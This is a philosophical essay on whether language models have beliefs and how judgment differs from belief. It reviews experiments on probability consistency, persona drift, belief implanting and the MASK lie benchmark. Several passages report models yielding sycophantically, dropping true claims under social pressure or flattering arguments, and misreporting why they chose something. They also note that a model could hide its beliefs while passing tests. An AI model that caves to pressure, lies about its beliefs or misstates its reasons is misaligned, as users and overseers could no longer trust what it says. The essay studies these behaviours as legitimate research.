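A model that gives an event a 60 per cent probability but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 seems to contradict itself. The bet wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the average gain is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive whenever p is more than one third. At 60 per cent, the model would gain 0.8 points on average, so it should accept.

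Smolin and Wilder gave the models the same decision in two other forms. In one, they told the model to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 33.3 per cent. In the other, they said that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. If p is the probability of disease, the average loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is again better when p is more than one third. They did the same with bets at 4:1, 9:1 and 19:1, which correspond to thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

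For each form, Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief at which the model actually switched from no to yes. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the form, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, which also switched closest to the thresholds in their instructions. Smolin and Wilder don't assume that the differences are irrational, since a cautious agent might reasonably dislike bets.

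Even in the weaker models, a higher z made a yes more likely in all three forms. Smolin and Wilder therefore think these models may have degrees of belief that they don't hold as exact probabilities. Similarly, a thermometer with badly spaced markings rises as the room warms but shows the wrong temperature.

### Does the number belong to the model or the instance?

Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning showed that a model's probability for a case depends partly on the reasoning it happens to write first. They then extended the experiment to decisions by having the model reason about each case 20 separate times and answer all 16 questions after each time. They tried to predict some answers from others that followed the same reasoning, and then from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

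Answers that followed different reasoning were usually still informative, as we would expect if instances of one model have similar beliefs. But answers that followed the same reasoning generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better. If z is a degree of belief, part of it comes from the weights and the facts of the case, and part forms while an instance is thinking.

The comparison also tests a simpler explanation of the main results, that the facts of a case produce all the agreement between a model's answers. Almost any sensible procedure would give an elderly patient with high blood pressure a high probability of kidney disease and also recommend screening. Two instances considering the same patient have the same facts, so if one instance's answers match each other better than they match the other instance's, something besides the facts must connect the answers within an instance.

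The written reasoning is the obvious candidate for a common source of the answers, because the instance reads it before giving each one. The instructions for the reasoning didn't ask for a probability, so the model usually had to work out what the text implied for a bet at 9:1. A sceptic could say that the model only copies a verdict from the text, but this is less plausible than it would be if the text stated a probability.

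### Predictable choices and unreliable reasons

A model may report accurately how likely it thinks something is and still misreport why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on every attribute. When the options were drugs, the attributes were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. The model had to pick the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the attribute that mattered most.

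Freedman and Toni used 400 of these problems to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute, then predicted its choices in 100 new problems from those weights. They did this for four families of models, with and without extended reasoning, and for choices about public policy and software as well as drugs. The predictions were right 80.4 per cent of the time. But the attribute the model named was the one with the most influence, according to the weights, only 61.0 per cent of the time. Asking the model separately to score how decisive each attribute was gave a similar result, 61.3 per cent.

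Some of the mismatches came from close calls, where two attributes mattered almost equally. The models named the wrong attribute in 42 per cent of the closest quarter of cases and 11 per cent of the clearest quarter. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, models almost never named border thickness, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

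To check that the weights reflected something real, the study examined 314 cases where the named attribute and the inferred one differed. Removing the inferred attribute from the problem changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the named one. The inferred attribute was usually the better guide to what the choice depended on.

Freedman and Toni describe this as a weak form of "superficial belief", borrowing from Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on outward patterns of behaviour. The weights may not represent beliefs, because a model that gives safety a lot of weight may believe that safe drugs lead to better outcomes over five years, or it may favour safe drugs whatever the stated goal. Smolin and Wilder's z is easier to interpret as a belief because it concerns a fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and stays the same while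 the payoffs change.

### Beliefs in a test for lies

Smolin and Wilder describe MASK, the benchmark with the secret service agent, as resting on the premise that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and judge lies against them. In effect, the belief is the answer the model gives when researchers try to find out what it holds true. A statement that contradicts that answer counts as a lie, and a false statement that agrees with it counts as a mistake.

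This works best when the elicited answer is stable. If a model consistently gives a 95 per cent chance that someone has stolen the documents, and then assures the President that they are secure, the assurance clearly conflicts with its earlier answers. If its answers vary between 40 and 70 per cent, the same assurance may just be another noisy answer. Before putting the model under any pressure to lie, researchers could measure its belief more reliably by inferring it from many answers and decisions, as Smolin and Wilder did.

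Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests, as long as it acted in line with the false report. Similarly, a dishonest doctor who wrote false probabilities in the notes and treated patients accordingly would look as consistent as an honest one.

### What a sceptic can accept

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models have beliefs. A bank's software might calculate one risk score for each customer and use it to approve loans, set interest rates and fix credit limits. That score would predict everything the software did, but few people would say the software believed a customer was going to default.

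In a blog post on the psychology of language models, Wilder agrees that predictability isn't enough. He thinks we also need a standard for what a rational agent would believe and do in the circumstances, because strange enough beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour. The constraints on z are such a standard. For an interpretationist, a model that meets it across many subjects has much of what it needs to count as having beliefs. The bank's software is a weaker candidate because its score concerns one question and can't combine with anything else.

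A representationalist will want to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to z. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from answers alone, so it may summarise several internal processes that usually agree. Keeling and Street have a similar concern, since they take a credence to be a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. Researchers could look for such a state by training a probe to predict z from the model's activations, then altering those activations and checking whether the model's bets, thresholds and stated probabilities all move together.

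The tests also cover only single decisions about questions with two possible answers. They don't show whether a coding agent that works for hours has one degree of belief about the cause of a bug or a different one each time it considers the matter.

Sceptics who rely on models' inconsistency have a harder case to make because people are inconsistent too. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also turn vague beliefs into numbers imperfectly, break the rules of probability and give different answers depending on how someone asks. Yamin and colleagues note that asking people for their beliefs can change what they do afterwards, so economists often judge a method of eliciting beliefs by how well those beliefs predict people's actions. This problem is easier to avoid with models, since researchers can ask for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, where neither answer can affect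 the other.

This reply shows that a model can have beliefs despite some inconsistency, but not despite any amount of it. Its answers must have enough in common for one to predict another, which is true of the strongest models in these tests and much less true of the weakest. The reply also won't persuade Jenson, who would drop the concept of belief from the science of people because of such conflicts.

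## How do models and people differ in what they hold true?

People contradict themselves too, so a model's inconsistency distinguishes it from people only if they would be more consistent in the same situation. The differences that matter for belief are who has the belief, how they store and change it, how well it holds up under pressure, and whether being wrong has consequences for them. Many other differences, such as reading speed, have little to do with belief.

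### Who the believer is

It is harder to know whom to ask for a language model's real opinion than for a person's, because the same weights produce many conversations at once and many characters within them. A barrister may argue for a tenant on Monday and a landlord on Tuesday, but she is one person with one set of memories, so we can ask her what she really thinks.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to the thread of a conversation, a series of model instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The model itself is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between conversations for one set of beliefs to fit it. A particular computer is unsuitable because one conversation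 can move between several. The model as it runs in one conversation is a better candidate, but a company can switch to a different model halfway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

Something spread over many machines can still be real. The blog post *are llms persisting interlocutors* reports a comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on computers around the world but which shoppers use as a single lasting object.

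Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model disrupts more than Chalmers allows. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every token, and later steps draw on them. In one experiment, Claude had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and researchers found a representation of "rabbit" before Claude had started the second line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the plan to end on "rabbit". It might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind would have taken over, if there are minds here at all.

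They also think Chalmers pays too little attention to characters. He has received hundreds of emails from people convinced that a new being, whom he calls "Aura", has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by recording the activations of three open models in 275 roles. The roles differed mainly in how close they were to the usual helpful assistant. In a long conversation about the model's own experience, Qwen 3 32B moved steadily away from the assistant and began to talk like Aura. When the researchers held its activations near the assistant's, it didn't talk like Aura.

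Beckmann and Butlin use such results to propose two more candidates. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which the model keeps to a single character. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a character, across all the conversations where that character appears.

Suppose a model says at the start of a conversation that it has no experiences and, after an hour of questions about its inner life, says that it is conscious. The candidates disagree about whether anyone has changed their mind:

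| Candidate | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model | The same weights produced both answers, so it has no settled belief on the matter |
| The model in one conversation | One believer changed its mind |
| The thread | One believer changed its mind, even if the company switched models in between |
| Instance-persona | One believer gave way to another that disagrees with it |
| Model-persona | Two believers disagree, and each also appears in other conversations |

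With a person, we would say she had changed her mind. We say this even of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his head. Gage kept his memories, and the later character in a conversation can likewise draw on everything the model stored while playing the earlier one. Beckmann and Butlin admit this is a problem for the instance-persona view, because the second mind would begin with someone else's past.

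In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin altered the stored activations from Qwen's earlier turns as Aura, leaving the text of the conversation unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations, and a language model every time with the altered ones. A character therefore depends partly on stored activations, not just on the transcript. This doesn't show that the character is a separate believer, and Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that people probably don't mean a region of activations when they ordinarily talk about an AI.

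Some critics object to calling any of these states beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that if one instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, the term describes a prediction about the context rather than a psychological state. The objection is strongest if the instruction reverses what the model represents as true as well as what it writes.

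*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained a probe to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, including cases where a user had told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot came to claim that it was conscious, or that it was a god. The probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but its classifications reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, they flipped each time the model switched sides.

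Lampinen and colleagues think these changes reflect role play rather than a change of belief. They saw much smaller changes when the model had only written a science fiction story on the same theme. A debater who argues both sides presumably keeps one opinion throughout, but if Gemma had such an opinion about consciousness, this probe didn't detect it.

The problem seems to be confined to certain subjects. Gemma answered 99 per cent of the general questions correctly with no earlier conversation and 95 per cent after either of these two conversations. On questions about chakras, its score fell from 78 per cent to zero after a conversation about them. Beckmann and Butlin also cite Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that convincing impersonations of historical figures left a model's representations of truth largely intact. The geographer who denied that Paris was ever a capital may be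 more like one of those impersonations, and his denial more like the barrister's speech. The candidates will therefore usually agree on ordinary facts. They are most likely to disagree about what the model says of itself and about whatever the conversation has been aimed at changing.

### Learning something and keeping it

Someone who hears on Monday that a friend has moved to Leeds can use the fact on Tuesday without hearing it again. They will also stop expecting to meet the friend at the local shop. A language model has no single process that does all this. It retains what it learns in training but usually needs many examples to learn it, and it loses what it reads in the context window when the conversation ends.

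What a model could do with a fact has also depended on whether it learned the fact in training or read it in the context window. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models failed to answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", although models could work out such reversals when the fact was in the context window. The researchers called this the reversal curse. People also recall some things best in the order they learned them, such as the alphabet, but most would be able to answer the question about the composer.

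Later work suggests that the reversal curse comes from how developers present facts in training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and other colleagues confirmed that models usually draw conclusions more flexibly from text in their context than from training. But trained models could handle reversals when the new facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Training also worked better when the data included conclusions that a model had drawn from the facts in context. The synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts may have worked well for a similar reason, since they present the same fact in many settings.

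Agents can now also keep notes between conversations. Whether these notes amount to beliefs is a new version of an old question about people. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there. They argued that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks, because he always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts it.

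An agent that reads its notes at the start of every session is in much the same position. An agent that searches a large archive is in a weaker position, because it may not find the relevant note when it needs it. In one respect, a file of notes may fit folk psychology better than the brain does, because an engineer can make an agent lose a single belief, as Henry did, by deleting one line. The agent may still work out the missing fact from other notes, though.

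But a note holds only what someone thought to write down. A person who works at a company for a month also picks up habits and a sense of what tends to go wrong, without having to record them. An agent's weights don't change as it works, so it carries over much less of this until its developers train it again.

### Holding on to a belief under pressure

Most people wouldn't give up the claim that 2 + 2 = 4 if a stranger out-argued them. They would assume the argument had a flaw, even if they couldn't find it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for this kind of resistance in language models, using five claims: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, people landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain.

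Each model faced 20 turns of pressure in a single conversation, with no evidence offered against the claim itself. The pressure included appeals to friendship and trust, and arguments that the model's confidence was only a product of its training, so it couldn't really know anything. Every model tested in October 2025 gave up the claim, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 agreed that the Earth is flat when asked to take a risk "just between us".

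In February 2026 the researchers tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some resisted the appeals to friendship and pointed out the trick, but they too eventually gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything. None kept the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, though that looks like the obvious response.

The scoring was strict. A model counted as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of five runs, and suspending judgement counted the same as accepting the falsehood. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) shows why the second choice matters. In one very small model, simple pushback caused more switches to a wrong answer than emotional pushback did. When the count also included answers the model had merely abandoned, emotional pushback seemed to have the larger effect, though that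 difference could have been chance.

A single argument can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, without saying that their answer was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3 per cent of its correct answers and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 per cent. Qwen3.5-35B had the lowest rate of the seven models, at 17.5 per cent. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself raised the average rate by about seven percentage points. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so they had little chance to look for the flaw in the argument.

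*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven more recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral stories. After a model gave its verdict, a user replied fairly confidently with the opposite opinion. The paper compared how often models changed their verdicts in these exchanges with how often they did so in the same exchanges with that reply deleted. The user's opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5, but it made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often.

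For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 25.5 points overall and about 92 points on the ten stories where its repeated verdicts were most divided. A degree of belief should behave roughly this way, since people also defer more when they are unsure. But even on stories where Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict every time, the opinion still had an effect of 17.5 points.

A single tendency to yield to users doesn't explain these results, because the models most affected by a contrary opinion generally weren't the ones most affected when a user simply questioned the answer. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself in response to what it found, while another dropped correct answers without showing any working or responding to any reason.

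*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a model's initial confidence was a poor predictor of which answers it would give up, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When models switched, the average probability they gave the new answer rose from 0.06 to 0.92. Wrong answers could have this effect even when the text attributed them to nobody. The disagreement with Huang and Zhang may come from how each study measured certainty. They asked repeatedly, whereas this study used output probabilities, and Pal and colleagues found that the two measures can point in opposite directions.

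Models can also change their positions when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9 per cent. Reading alone had smaller effects. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2 per cent of survey questions and GPT-5 to 13.5 per cent. When the models had to choose a tool or an action that implied a view, their choices often changed too, though not always by the same amount as their stated views.

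People should sometimes change their minds after ten rounds of argument, so a model's changed answer to a moral dilemma isn't necessarily a failure. But a model without a memory starts its next conversation with the opinion it had before the debate, whereas a person who has been persuaded will usually still be persuaded the next morning.

People are also less consistent than this comparison might suggest. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to gamble on saving everyone, 72 per cent chose certainty. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a gamble on nobody dying, 78 per cent chose the gamble. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed some of people's answers on a questionnaire about moral issues. Most participants missed at least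 one change, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

People sometimes give in to social pressure even on simple facts. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given the same obviously wrong answer, and they repeated that answer about a third of the time. Some said afterwards that they had known it was wrong but went along with the group.

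Changing an answer when a moral question is reworded therefore doesn't distinguish models from people, but giving up a belief in arithmetic after a discussion of scepticism might. Sokol and colleagues predict that people given the same script would more often concede the argument but keep the belief, though they didn't test any people. They also expect that people who did give up the belief would do so for different reasons, whereas the same sequence of moves worked on multiple models.

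### The seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think these comparisons miss the main point. In their view, language models don't form beliefs at all. They describe a model's answer as a random walk from word to word, guided by what usually follows what, and they list seven differences between this and human judgement:

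- **Grounding:** people start from what they perceive and from contact with others, while models start from text.
- **Parsing:** people take in a situation, while models cut a string of characters into tokens.
- **Experience:** people draw on remembered events and an intuitive sense of how objects and minds work, while models draw on statistical associations.
- **Motivation:** emotions and goals guide people's thinking, while models have no aims of their own.
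- **Causality:** people reason about causes, while models rely on correlations.
- **Metacognition:** people notice when they are unsure and can decline to judge, while models must always produce an answer.
- **Value:** people's judgements express what they care about and have consequences for them, while a model's do not.

Some of these claims are true but prove little. A model does start from tokens, which can split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", but what matters is how later stages process them. The eye also starts by breaking a scene into separate signals, and people can still recognise faces.

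Quattrociocchi and colleagues' strongest claim is that models track patterns in language without forming a model of the world, however large they become. Othello-GPT is a small-scale counterexample because it represents the game board internally. They also claim that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones, but Gemma's activations did separate them on general questions, even after long and strange conversations. Their argument from how a model generates text also looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. None of this shows how complete or accurate a large model's picture of the world is.

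The claim about causes has some support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships than on familiar ones. Some researchers reply that models can predict that a glass will shatter on tile but not on a pillow, but this is weak evidence because plenty of text describes broken glasses. Debugging a program that nobody has written about is a better test. A coding agent has to guess what is causing the fault, change that part, and see whether the fault disappears. An agent that does this reliably is using more than a correlation between words, even if its grasp of causes is patchier than an engineer's.

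Quattrociocchi and colleagues overstate the difference in self-monitoring when they write that models "lack metacognition entirely". A model has to produce some text, but the text can be "I don't know". In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey traced what determined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions about people. The model declined by default, unless features that responded to familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, switched this default off. When the researchers activated such features for an invented name, Michael Batkin, the model made up the answer that he played chess. So the model had an internal signal for whether it had information about someone, and could invent facts when the signal was wrong.

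This monitoring is still poor, since models kept answering even when mistakes carried heavy penalties. People are often overconfident too, but they can usually tell when they have never heard of someone.

The claims about motivation and value are the hardest to test. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it prefers a task. When the model played its usual assistant character, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but when it played an "evil" character, the signal was strong for phishing. Models therefore have something that works like a preference, though it depends on the character. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cautions that a language model's signs of caring about something could come from imitating people, since that is how it learned to write.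 An animal's signs of pain don't raise this doubt, because nobody supposes that it learned them by imitation.

### A colleague and a coding agent

Suppose a company moves its database to a new server on Monday and tells both an engineer and a coding agent. On Tuesday, the engineer remembers the move and the agent reads about it in its notes. If either tries the old address, they get an error message and can work out what went wrong. For facts like this, tools and memory have removed much of the gap that Shanahan saw between a person and a bare model, and most of the gap in how long each retains a new fact.

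By Friday, the engineer has a better feel for the new system, including things she couldn't put into words, while the agent has a longer file. A second copy of the agent, started without the file, still looks for the old server. We can call the copy another believer or say that one believer holds contradictory views, a choice we don't have to make about the engineer. A persistent user might also persuade the agent to go back to the old address, though this is harder with the steadiest recent models than it was with those of 2025.

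The engineer also has her own reasons to check, because if she is wrong about the server, she may miss a deadline and have to explain herself to her manager. The agent may check just as carefully because its developers trained it to, but as far as anyone knows, it makes no difference to the agent whether it was right.

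## What is a judgment, and how can it come apart from belief?

When the engineer reads on Monday that the database has moved, she judges that the old address no longer works. On Tuesday she still believes this and avoids the old address, though she hasn't thought about it since. A judgment usually leads to a standing belief in this way, so people rarely need to distinguish the two.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, imagines a driver, Ben, whose judgment and belief differ. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month, and he realises at once that he will have to take another route. Yet he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings, and he also forgets to allow extra time for the journey.

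### Four uses of the word

Philosophers and psychologists use "judgment" in at least four senses. In the broadest, a judgment is an event in which someone takes something to be true. Ball's *Judgment* gives an example from *Lord of the Flies*, in which Ralph glimpses one of the boys hunting him and judges that it is Bill. *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* compares such an event to crossing a finish line, which happens at a moment. We can ask how long Ralph has believed that the boy is Bill, but not how long he spent judging it.

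In a narrower use, a judgment is an act by which a thinker settles a question for reasons. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, define it as mentally affirming a proposition with the aim of getting its truth value right. Affirming a proposition to yourself for another purpose, such as telling a story or trying out a hypothesis, is not a judgment. The aim of getting the truth value right would explain why we can't judge at will. If someone offers you money to judge that it is raining, you can imagine that it is, but you can't conclude that it is. *Judging and the Scope of Mental Agency* (2009) instead explains this by the fact that we experience our judgments as responses to evidence.

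Some philosophers use "judgment" only for conscious episodes. Jenkins (2018), in *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*, takes it as obvious that judgments are conscious, though others dispute this. But having a conscious thought isn't enough to make a judgment. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, discusses a nervous passenger who keeps thinking that the plane is going to crash, while knowing full well that there is no real evidence for it. Cassam suggests that having such a thought is, or is close to, silently saying the words to oneself, and the passenger does this without affirming them.

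In psychology, a judgment is often just an estimate or rating that someone gives in response to a task, such as how long a line is or how likely a patient is to have a disease. A person can make a judgment in this sense without deliberating or even believing it. For example, people in Asch's experiments who knowingly gave the wrong length for a line still made judgments.

### Judging and guessing

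Ernest Sosa treats judgment as an act in *Judgment and Agency* (2015). As Ball explains, Sosa compares a judgment to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it is accurate because it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Sosa, to judge something is to affirm it in an attempt to affirm aptly, that is, to get the answer right through competence.

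This separates judgments from guesses. A quiz contestant who has no idea of the answer and picks one anyway wants to be right but isn't relying on any competence. This also rules out cases where an athlete tells herself "you can do it" to improve her performance.

*A Simpler Model of Judgment* replies that judgment aims only at being correct, and that Sosa doesn't need the further aim to distinguish it from guessing. Holguín argues instead, in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, that to think something is roughly to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, which can be rational even with a very low credence. If the favourite in a twenty-horse race has a 15 per cent chance of winning, you can reasonably think that it will win. If some judgments are like this, a person's verdict may show which answer they prefer but not that they consider it probable.

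A more basic objection is that judgments may not have aims at all. When you reach for a glass because you want a gin and tonic, you have to believe that the glass contains one. Similarly, if judging that it will rain means affirming this in order to affirm the truth, you would first have to believe something like "rain is the true answer". But anyone who believes that already believes it will rain, so it is hard to see how the judgment could produce that belief. We seem to go straight from the forecast to the conclusion that it will rain. *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* makes this argument. It allows that judging is something we do, and that we do it because of evidence, so the argument, if right, rules out only the idea that we judge for a purpose.

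### How a judgment leads to a belief

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans wanted to reserve the word "belief" for a state connected with judgment, and therefore with reasons. He thought the misleading look of the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion was information from the senses rather than a belief, because the lines look the same whatever people conclude about them.

Evans also observed that we normally find out what we believe by thinking about the world. If someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you consider how likely war is, not the contents of your mind. Cassam points out that this works only if what you conclude determines what you believe, and it doesn't always. In an example he borrows from Christopher Peacocke, a woman judges, for excellent reasons, that undergraduate degrees from other countries are as good as those from her own, but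 her hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it.

Cassam argues that judgment and belief can differ because judging is a mental action, whereas believing is a state. We can say "I am judging that it will rain", but "I am believing that it will rain" sounds wrong. Judging that something is true should lead a person to believe it, but other influences, such as prejudice, can prevent this. A belief can also persist without the judgment. For example, a father may realise he is convinced that his son is a great painter, while admitting that the evidence is too weak to support this. People's judgments are therefore good but fallible evidence of what they believe. Silins defends a similar view in *Introspection and Inference*.

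Philosophers disagree about what happens when a judgment does lead to a belief. Cassam seems to think that the judgment causes the belief. Shah and Velleman describe someone affirming a proposition in such a way that it sticks in the mind, and they admit that nobody can say exactly how this happens. Jenkins objects that people deliberate to find something out, and think they have succeeded when they reach a conclusion. If the judgment only caused a belief, they would have taken only a step towards success at the moment of judging.

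Jenkins suggests instead that judging and coming to believe can be the same event under two descriptions, just as a couple's wedding is the event of their becoming married. Matthew Boyle had argued that this is impossible because if you believe something when you judge it, you already believed it, so the judgment can't form the belief. Jenkins responds with the example of a boss saying "You're fired". The employee is jobless when the boss says it but was not jobless before. Jenkins's proposal covers only the judgments that do produce beliefs, so it is compatible with Cassam's examples.

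Making up one's mind may also produce something other than a belief. *Belief and Knowledge*, a blog post that builds on Frankish's work, discusses a juror who considers the evidence and decides that the defendant is guilty. It argues that she may have formed an intention to think and act from then on as though he were guilty. This resembles Bratman's acceptance, except that the juror bases her decision on the evidence, not on what she stands to lose.

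### Sincere judgments and contrary habits

Ben forgets, but some of the people Schwitzgebel describes never waver in their judgments. One is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and forcefully. Yet when she looks at a new class, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more if it comes from a black student, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a job applicant is intelligent if the applicant is black. She may know this about herself and be trying to change.

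Kaipeng has accepted the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad. He still trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain.

Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet definitely judges that the races are equal, but that her belief is "in-between", meaning that it isn't quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. On his dispositionalist view, a belief is a pattern of dispositions, and a person can have some of them and lack others. Some exceptions to the pattern can be excused, but if we excused every one, we could credit anybody with any belief. So some people must have only part of the pattern, and no sharp line separates them from people who have enough of it to count as believing.

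He compares Juliet to a computer that rarely crashes except after printing. Its owner might call it stable if his son wants to play games on it, and unstable if a friend wants to print her dissertation. The most careful answer is to say when it crashes. Likewise, if someone wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality, but a black student warning another about Juliet's class can fairly say that Juliet doesn't.

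Not every conflict between judgment and reaction is an in-between case. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes it will hold him, because he departs from the pattern in only a narrow way. Juliet's departure is broad and includes many smaller judgments about particular students and applicants.

### Does Juliet believe it?

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes the races are equal, because belief governs our considered responses. They would attribute her habits to some other state, such as Gendler's alief. Marley-Payne notes in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that this view draws some of its appeal from the idea that only speech and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to involve beliefs. Schwitzgebel answers that automatic responses are often intelligent. Logic teachers spot a fallacy at a glance, and someone who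 starts parking in a new place may turn the right way out of the office without thinking. Like Jenson, he adds that considered opinions can resist evidence, since Juliet's may depend as much on her politics as on the research.

His other reason for rejecting this reading is practical. If sincere judgment were enough for belief, people could too easily conclude that they were free of racism. He acknowledges that this is a reason for using the word "belief" in a certain way. Someone who mainly wants to predict what Juliet will say in print could reasonably prefer a different usage.

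David Hunter's view implies that Juliet believes the races are unequal but disowns that belief, much as a smoker may disown the desire for a cigarette. If Schwitzgebel had to answer yes or no, he would also say she believes it, since that fits most of her daily life. But that answer leaves out what she concludes when she thinks hardest about the question. Hunter's view also implies that Kaipeng believes death is bad while regarding that belief as false, which people don't say about themselves.

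Brie Gertler seems to hold that people like Juliet have both beliefs. Schwitzgebel finds this confusing until someone explains in which respects Juliet acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't, and he thinks that saying she believes both then adds nothing. Representationalists could reply that she stores two contradictory representations. But Schwitzgebel points out that a representation has to be well integrated with the rest of a person's thinking to count as a belief, and neither of Juliet's would be.

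Darrell Rowbottom thinks that people's degrees of belief may shift with the situation. Schwitzgebel objects that this view leaves open what Juliet believes when she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. He also objects that she can have egalitarian and biased reactions at once, for instance when she agrees with a black student's essay on equality while giving it too low a mark.

Rowbottom replies in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that only certain triggers cause a shift, so Juliet can have a definite degree of belief while she mows. In one of the two kinds of shift he describes, new information makes a different conditional degree of belief apply. Suppose Kaipeng's degree of belief that death is bad is 0.1 if death is not imminent and 0.9 if it is. In the barracks the lower figure applies, and he sincerely says that death is not bad. On the battlefield he realises that death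 is imminent, the higher figure applies, and he trembles. Rowbottom accepts that someone with these degrees of belief isn't ideally rational.

In the other kind of shift, the information stays the same but the person's mood changes. When a child is born, Antonio feels certain that God is involved, but he finds the idea foolish when the church gossips invade his house.

Rowbottom suggests that, in the case of the essay, Juliet's degree of belief may fluctuate too fast for anyone to notice. She may also be mistaken about how confident she is, and sincerely affirm equality when her degree of belief in it is low. But if her degree of belief is low throughout, it has not shifted, and the explanation is closer to Hunter's. Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in some cases.

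We could test this by questioning Kaipeng on the battlefield. If he says that death is bad, his judgment has changed along with his behaviour, as we would expect if his degree of belief had shifted. If he trembles while sincerely repeating the Stoic arguments, his judgment has stayed the same, and Schwitzgebel's description fits better. Different explanations may suit different people. Schwitzgebel allows that Ben might fully believe the bridge is closed just after reading the email, then slip back into an in-between state.

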